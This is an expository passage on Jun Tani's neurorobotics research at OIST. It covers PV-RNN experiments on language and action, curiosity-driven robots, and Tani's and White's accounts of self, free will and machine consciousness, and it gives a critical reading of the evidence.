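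Yamabico's planner had also worked backwards from a goal, but PV-RNN adds a penalty for departing from the prior. The search therefore favours movements like those the robot has learned, for which its predictions are more likely to be right.

### Learning language and action together

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues used this kind of planning to study whether a robot can act on a combination of words it has never encountered, as Sugita and Tani had in 2005. The paper was published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The robot arm could grasp a five-centimetre block in any of five colours, move it in four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow block. Counting each direction and each target block as a separate verb gives eight verbs and, with the five colours, 40 combinations.

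A programmed controller moved the arm ten times for each combination, with the blocks in different places, while a camera recorded it. One part of the network learned the images, another the joint angles and a third the sentences. A PV-RNN connected them, and parametric bias values linked each sentence to its movements, as in the 2005 robot. The network also had a mechanism for visual attention and two memories for images, which Jeffrey Queißer and others had developed.

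Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave the network a sentence as its goal, and it had to predict the right movement and the matching camera images. They compared these predictions with a recording of the correct action. In a separate test, they showed the network a movement, and it had to produce the sentence. They repeated this with smaller vocabularies and held out different shares of the combinations.

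| Combinations trained | Error, known sentence with new block positions | Error, new sentence | New sentences named correctly from movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 24 of 40 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 68% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 62% |
| 12 of 30 | 0.035 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 62% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 59% |

When the robot trained on about 80% of the combinations, it handled new sentences better with a larger vocabulary. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues concluded that variety in training improves generalisation. But at that percentage, a larger vocabulary also meant more training combinations. With 12 training combinations, the robot did worse on the set of 30 than on the set of 15. With 24, it planned about as well on the set of 40 as on the set of 30, and was better at naming on the set of 40.

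The results therefore do not show that a larger vocabulary helps by itself. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also suggest that the experience a learner needs might grow with the sum of the numbers of verbs and nouns, not with their product, and the results fit this idea. For five nouns and eight verbs, the sum is 13 and the product is 40. If this held for vocabularies of hundreds of words, it would help explain how children learn a language from so few examples, but an experiment with 40 combinations is too small to show whether it does.

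The error scores also understate the robot's failures. When it failed, it usually imagined a smooth movement with the wrong block or the wrong action, which added little to the average error. In the naming test, which counts each answer as right or wrong, the best network failed on 29% of new sentences. It failed almost as often on familiar sentences with new block positions, which suggests that noisy images were part of the problem.

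The arm never carried out the plans in these tests. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and an error of one pixel in the small camera image could misplace a block by several centimetres. OIST's publicity piece, *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, went well beyond these results. It contrasts PV-RNN with large language models and suggests that the word "suffering" would carry more emotional weight for a PV-RNN, because it learns meanings through a body. The robot had learned to grasp, move and stack blocks, and the experiment did not deal with emotion.

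### Curiosity

While the arm had learned from recordings of correct actions, the simulated robot in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) found the actions for itself. It had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. In each trial it received a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell" and had 30 steps to carry it out in an arena with two objects. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 commands. The robot trained on 60 of them and was tested on the other 120.

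Carrying out the command earned a reward. Whenever the robot achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, a simulated tutor also named what it had done. Since planning each movement from scratch is slow, Tinker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate network that chose actions directly. It learned to minimise

$$G = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p] - r - \mathcal{H},$$

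where $r$ is the reward for obeying the command and $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the robot's movements are. The divergence between posterior and prior, a cost in ordinary free energy, has become a reward. It is large when an observation changes the network's estimate, so the robot seeks out experiences from which it can learn. Meanwhile the predicting network learns from those experiences, and they stop being surprising.

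After 60,000 rounds of training, the ten curious robots carried out 85.1% of the new commands on average. Robots without the curiosity term carried out 41%, but reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so curiosity made learning much faster but wasn't necessary for it. The robots mastered the trained commands before the new ones, and took longest to learn to push objects left or right.

Vocabulary size had a larger effect here than in the experiment with the arm. With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on new commands fell to 29%. Tinker and colleagues again trained on a third of the commands, so these robots practised 16 instead of 60, and the comparison again does not separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the number of examples.

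They also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots did fairly well on these exceptions at first, got worse as they learned the general rule, and then recovered. Children go through a similar stage when they say "goed" after correctly saying "went". The robots' final success on the exceptions was less consistent than this pattern, averaging 51% and ranging from 5% to 90%.

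The paper has since appeared in *Science Advances*. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Theodore Tinker, a doctoral student in the unit, credits the curious robots with "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". The experiment supports the narrower claim that they could act on three-part commands that recombined familiar words. Every command had the same form, and the robots could not ask questions or speak. Tinker and colleagues describe the set-up as a simplified testbed, without the social life or earlier development that prepares a child for language.

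Some of the unit's recent work returns to human teachers and physical robots. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) taught a humanoid to pick up a cylinder and put it back in the centre of its workspace, one demonstration at a time. In one condition, the tutor guided the robot's passive arms. In the other, the robot tried the task itself and the tutor intervened when necessary. The shared attempts produced more consistent movements and steadier learning over ten stages, and the robot gradually needed less help. Because the human tutor was one of the experimenters, Fukushima and Tani repeated the comparison with an AI tutor and found the same advantage. The study covered only this task, with one object in a space 36 centimetres across.

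### Habits and the sense of agency

Kenji Doya, who worked on the curiosity study, also worked with Dongqi Han, Tani and another colleague on the older question of how an agent divides its behaviour between habits and goals. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Variational Bayes, the statistical method behind PV-RNN, suits this problem well because a prior can represent what the agent usually does in a situation, and a goal can shift the posterior away from it. Habit and planning can then be parts of one calculation instead of two competing systems.

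Wataru Ohata worked with Tani on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. They began with simulated imitation in 2020 and published a study of human-robot interaction in *npj Complexity* in 2025. According to OIST, the research used a free-energy model of social interaction to examine how this feeling changes when two partners act together. The person in such an experiment can report feeling in control, which the robot's internal states alone cannot show.

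## Tani's account of self, free will and consciousness in robots

In the late 1990s Tani began to treat prediction error as the event in which an agent notices itself. He set out the idea in *An Interpretation of the “Self” From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (1998) and developed it in a 2009 paper on criticality. His book *Exploring Robotic Minds* (2016) combines it with an overview of his robot experiments. He argues there that the conflict between top-down and bottom-up processes has a structure, and that understanding this structure could help with the problems of consciousness and free will. He and the philosopher Jeffrey White defended the account in three papers for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association (2016–2017) and returned to the self in a later review (Tani and White, 2020).

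### A robot that kept losing its way

The robot in the 1998 experiment drove clockwise around a closed workspace, with the wall on its left and two coloured objects on its right. The objects and three corners gave it five landmarks per circuit. The robot had only one camera, so it could not watch the wall and an object at the same time. Identifying an object could take several seconds, during which the robot could not steer.

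A recurrent network learned to predict which landmark would come next and where. After every 15 landmarks the robot "slept", meaning the network trained on the latest sequence together with sequences it generated from memory, so that new learning would not erase the old. Tani also gave the robot a running measure of how well its predictions matched what it found. The better the match, the more the predictions influenced what the robot recognised, and the less time it spent looking at each object.

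Tani ran three trials of 105 landmarks each, or about 21 circuits. For some stretches the robot drove smoothly and predicted the landmarks well. If the network ran on its own predictions during these stretches, it settled into a cycle of five states, one for each landmark. In other stretches the predictions failed, the robot's path meandered and the network's activity became irregular or chaotic. In the first trial, the robot did badly from the 60th landmark to the 74th and well from the 75th to the 89th, although nothing in the room had changed.

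The trouble came from a feedback loop involving the robot's body. After a wrong prediction, the robot looked at objects for longer and drifted off course while doing so. It then approached the next landmark from an odd angle and sometimes missed it. The network learned from this faulty sequence, which altered its later predictions.

In the third trial the robot did reduce its errors to a minimum. Tani then added a sharp corner to the workspace, and the errors stayed high for about 60 landmarks. The network needed seven more rounds of learning before it settled into a cycle of six. In a 2009 account of the experiment, Tani wrote that the errors had not disappeared completely in any of the three trials. The original paper describes the third as an exception, so breakdowns were common but not inevitable when the room stayed the same.

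### From prediction error to a self

Tani (2009), in *Autonomy of ’Self’ at Criticality*, started from robots that respond directly to their sensors, without a model of the world. They can behave in complicated ways, but he thought that people eventually see them as "steel balls in pinball machines". His argument for what they lack has four steps:

1. A robot that only reacts has no view of its own to project on the world.
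2. A predictive model, learned from the robot's own experience, supplies one.
3. The world sometimes contradicts the model's predictions.
4. In that conflict, the self becomes distinct from the world and is noticed.

Tani's claim that reactive robots have no view of the world rests partly on the boredom of people who watch them, which is weak evidence about the robots. His better reason is that a robot without expectations has nothing that events could contradict. If having a view means having expectations, the claim is close to true by definition.

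A learned model gives a robot expectations that depend on its history. The network developed differently in each of the three trials, although the room was the same. But Tani wrote in 1998 that he used "the subjective mind" only metaphorically, for a process that interprets the world through accumulated experience. The robot had a subjective mind in that sense, but this doesn't settle whether it had a point of view in the ordinary sense.

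Froese and Di Paolo discuss two kinds of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy means that a system acts independently of the experimenter in some relevant way. Constitutive autonomy means that a system creates and maintains its own identity under conditions that could destroy it, as living things do. Tani's robot had some behavioural autonomy, since nobody specified what it should predict, but it had no constitutive autonomy, because Tani built it and a failed prediction did not threaten its existence. In 2009 he related his robots to Martin Heidegger's idea that people exist authentically when they face the possibility of their own death. He conceded that death means nothing to the robots and that the comparison was metaphorical.

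The experiment shows that predictions can fail even in a constant environment. Tani thought this must happen to any agent with a body, because its senses and memory are limited and its movements take time. However, this robot's failures also depended on a rule Tani had programmed, which tied looking time to prediction error. A robot with a second camera might have become permanently stable.

The last step, from conflict to noticing a self, is the hardest to defend. Tani took it from Heidegger's example of a carpenter who is absorbed in hammering until something goes wrong, and only then becomes aware of the hammer and himself as separate things. But the carpenter is already conscious before anything goes wrong, so the example may explain when a conscious person attends to himself, but not how anything becomes conscious.

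Only the robot's running measure of prediction success registered the conflict. Tani had added this measure because he thought the design lacked a kind of "awareness" of how familiar its surroundings were. It changed how long the robot looked and how much its predictions counted. The experiment alone does not justify calling this self-consciousness. People can also think about themselves when nothing has gone wrong. Tani mentioned work by Olaf Blanke and Thomas Metzinger suggesting that a minimal self may need only passive bodily sensations, not action.

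If a self is noticed only during breakdowns, it comes and goes. Tani accepted this and cited the philosopher Galen Strawson, who compared the self to a string of pearls, each a separate thing. Tani attributed the continuity between these separate selves to the whole system of robot, memory and room, which persists through good and bad phases and follows a path that never repeats. He added that if the path settled permanently, no self would be seen. By that standard, the robot in the third trial was losing its self because it was learning the room too well, until Tani changed the room.

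### Criticality and three kinds of self

In 2009 Tani added that the robot's success made it fragile. As its errors fell, it spent less time looking at each landmark and came to expect only a single fixed image of each one. Eventually a small disturbance could disrupt the whole sequence.

He compared this with a sandpile model by the physicist Per Bak and colleagues. Grains fall one at a time and the sides grow steeper, until a single grain can start an avalanche. The pile reaches this critical state without outside adjustment, which is why Bak called it self-organised criticality. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of an avalanche of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Small avalanches are therefore common, and very large ones are rare but not negligible.

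As evidence, Tani counted the landmarks between large prediction errors and found that these intervals roughly followed a power law. But three runs of 105 landmarks yield few intervals, and none can be longer than a run. Over such a short range, several other distributions look much the same. He also measured the time between breakdowns, whereas the sandpile law describes their size. Tani acknowledged that he might need more data to confirm self-organised criticality. The rest of his account requires only that the breakdowns came at irregular intervals, which the data do show.

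Tani called the self in the navigation experiment a "minimal self", after the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, and used two other experiments to describe a social self and a self-referential one. In the first of these, a Sony humanoid with an RNNPB had learned four arm movements. Five people who did not know the movements each had an hour to discover as many as they could and perform them in time with the robot. At first, neither side could follow the other. Then they repeatedly synchronized and lost synchrony, and the lead passed back and forth. Most of the people said that the robot occasionally seemed to have a will of its own during this period. By the end, they could lead the robot from one movement to another.

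Tani concluded that people perceive another self in something they can predict only some of the time. This is a plausible account of when people attribute a self to a robot, and it could be true whether or not the robot has one.

The other experiment used a robot arm with the two-level network of 2003, which divided continuous movement into reusable pieces wherever the next movement was hard to predict. Tani related this to Edmund Husserl's philosophy of time. Someone who hears the notes "do mi so" still has an impression of "do" while hearing "mi", and already anticipates "so". Tani proposed that the experienced present lasts for as long as prediction runs smoothly. A prediction error ends it and turns the stretch that has just passed into an object that the system can later recall and recombine. On this view, a self-referential self begins when a system can handle its own past in this way.

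He thought a genuine self-referential self also required conflict. In one test, the experimenters moved an object while the arm was working, and the arm's plan wavered between two tasks for 10 to more than 30 steps. In one of five repetitions, the arm knocked the object off the table. The behavior varied like this only within a narrow range of a parameter that set the balance between top-down and bottom-up influence. The experimenters set the parameter by hand, so the arm did not reach the critical state by itself the way a sandpile does.

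### White and Tani on machine consciousness

The results so far leave open why conflict inside a network should feel like anything. White and Tani's third joint paper, *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches* (2017), approached this question through the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages well by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing. He did not rule out conscious machines, but he thought they would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate the brain.

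White and Tani replied with their own distinction, between simulated and formal consciousness. Simulated consciousness reproduces the outward signs of consciousness, such as convincing conversation. Formal consciousness is the structure from which they think consciousness arises, and it has three conditions. The system must move between stable and unstable states as it reconciles its intentions with what it perceives. It must develop a "private language", meaning internal states that get their significance from its own experience, and be able to translate them into common terms. It must also share a world of objects with other agents, which makes the translation possible. They held that Tani's robots meet these conditions and are "formally conscious".

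The reply answers part of Searle's argument, because the robots' internal states are not symbols that a programmer has assigned. But when Searle introduced the Chinese room in 1980, he considered putting the program inside a robot with a camera and motors. He answered that the person in the room would just receive more symbols. White and Tani also substitute the free-energy principle for the biological material of a brain. Searle would not accept this, since he thought the causal powers of the material were what mattered.

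The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed reproducing the patterns of activity that accompany consciousness. White and Tani objected that the same patterns might occur in a "zombie", a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience. This objection also applies to their own three conditions, which a zombie could meet. They suggested that people fail to recognise consciousness in a machine that meets the conditions because they are reluctant to face the same conflict in themselves. That might explain why people resist the conclusion that the machine is conscious, but it is not evidence that the conclusion is true.

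White and Tani also disagreed with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole that cannot be reduced to them, even without contact with the outside world. White and Tani held that consciousness appears when integration breaks down and the system has to restore it. They had no experiment that could decide between the two views. Dreams seem to favour Tononi's view, because people have vivid experiences while largely cut off from their surroundings, though Tani could answer that a dream may contain conflicts of its own.

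Both theories imply that very simple systems might be conscious. Tononi accepts that a light sensor with two states has one bit of consciousness. Tani's 1998 network had only 25 context units and 25 hidden units. Tani could exclude the Chiyoda alarm, which also compared predictions with readings, because it neither acted on the plant nor kept learning from its errors, but he cannot exclude the small wheeled robot on which he based his theory.

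White and Tani limited this implication by distinguishing levels of consciousness. They credited the robots with a basic form, which consists of a mismatch between what an agent expects and what it perceives, as when someone making coffee spills the milk. They did not credit them with "myth-consciousness", in which an agent grasps its life as a whole, although they thought future robots might develop it. A reader who finds even the basic form implausible in a network of this size has reason to doubt that the three conditions are sufficient.

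They also argued that minimising free energy cannot by itself explain consciousness. A system that only reduced its errors would reach equilibrium and then have nothing left to notice. By this argument, minimising free energy would not be enough to make Tani's later PV-RNN robots conscious.

### Chaos and free will

Tani's account of free will has to explain how an agent can do something nobody told it to do. In *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, he, Namikawa and Nishimoto asked whether a network with no randomness in it could learn to make choices that look random.

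An assistant guided the hands of a Sony humanoid as it repeatedly picked up an object and put it down in one of three positions, which the assistant chose at random each time. The network had slow, medium and fast levels, much like the MTRNN, and learned to predict what the robot saw and how its joints moved. When the robot later moved the object by itself, it reproduced a trained sequence for about seven moves on average, then continued with combinations that were not in the training data. When the researchers trained networks on choices with unequal probabilities, the networks reproduced those probabilities in simulation.

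The explanation is chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows roughly as

$$|\delta_n| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda n},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the initial difference, $\delta_n$ is the difference after $n$ steps and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. In the most chaotic phase of the 1998 robot, $\lambda$ was 0.14, so a small difference grew tenfold about every 16 steps. The same starting state always leads to the same choices, but an observer who knows the state only approximately soon cannot predict them.

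When the slow units were slow enough, the chaos was concentrated in them in 94 of 100 trained networks. When the researchers removed these units, the network could still produce single actions correctly but lost much of its ability to combine them. When the slow units were faster, chaos spread through the whole network and the robot dropped the object more often. Confining the chaos to the slow units therefore let the robot vary the order of its actions without disturbing the actions themselves. Chaos was less likely to appear when the training sequences were short.

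Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani connected this with experiments on human decisions. Benjamin Libet had found that a change in brain activity begins a few hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to press a button. Soon and colleagues later used brain imaging to predict which button people would press from activity up to seven seconds before the decision. The slow units offer a possible mechanism, in which unconscious activity settles the choice before people feel they have decided. However, PV-RNN can produce varied behaviour from learned randomness, so chaos is only one possible source of such behaviour.

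Whether this is free will depends on the definition. If free will requires that an agent could have chosen differently in exactly the same state, the robot lacks it, because the network is deterministic. Many philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism, but they usually require that a choice express the agent's own reasons or values. The robot had no reason to prefer left to right, and it had learned its probabilities from the assistant. The experiment does explain how behaviour can be spontaneous and unpredictable, which may be part of free will.

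Tani's account of consciousness involves a later experiment, which he described in his 2016 book and White and Tani discussed. A robot with an MTRNN combined movements it had learned, and Tani sometimes took hold of its hands to correct it. The resistance produced an error signal, which changed the network's internal state and made new movements more likely. White and Tani described a loop in which intentions arise spontaneously from memory and the robot acts on them. In their account, the robot becomes conscious of the result when it conflicts with the intention, and learning from this conflict changes the memory from which later intentions arise. Consciousness, in this account, does not start an action but can influence later ones.

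This proposal is more interesting than chaos alone because it gives consciousness a role and is consistent with Libet's timing. The robot demonstrates most of the loop, as its actions, errors and learning affect one another. But the loop would work the same way if the robot registered the error and felt nothing, so the experiment gives no reason to think that consciousness is part of the loop.

### Tani on current AI

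Tani was sceptical of conversational machines before the current ones existed. In 2009 he wrote that robots which had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, turned out to be "just machines having stochastic state transition tables". Such a table lists the probability of each possible next state. This description fits simple chatbots but not today's large language models, which are built on the transformer, a type of network that computes each next word from the preceding text through many layers of learned processing.

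In 2023 Fukushima and Tani compared how a transformer and a recurrent network learn attractors from a small number of examples, and found that the transformer generalised much less well. The result is relevant to how robots might learn from limited experience, but not to what transformers can do after training on vast amounts of text. In 2025 Tani wrote a commentary with Queißer and Oyama on hierarchy in predictive coding and transformers.

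White and Tani's conditions imply that fluent conversation is not evidence of consciousness. A model that only processes text would not meet the requirement of a shared world of objects, however well it wrote. A transformer that controlled a robot and kept learning from its mistakes would be harder to exclude, since the conditions do not specify a type of network.

Tani still speaks publicly about consciousness. In July 2024 he gave a keynote in Tokyo to the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness on the structural basis for the autonomy of consciousness. No talk title in OIST's *Recent Presentations*, which covers 2019 to May 2026, mentions AI safety.
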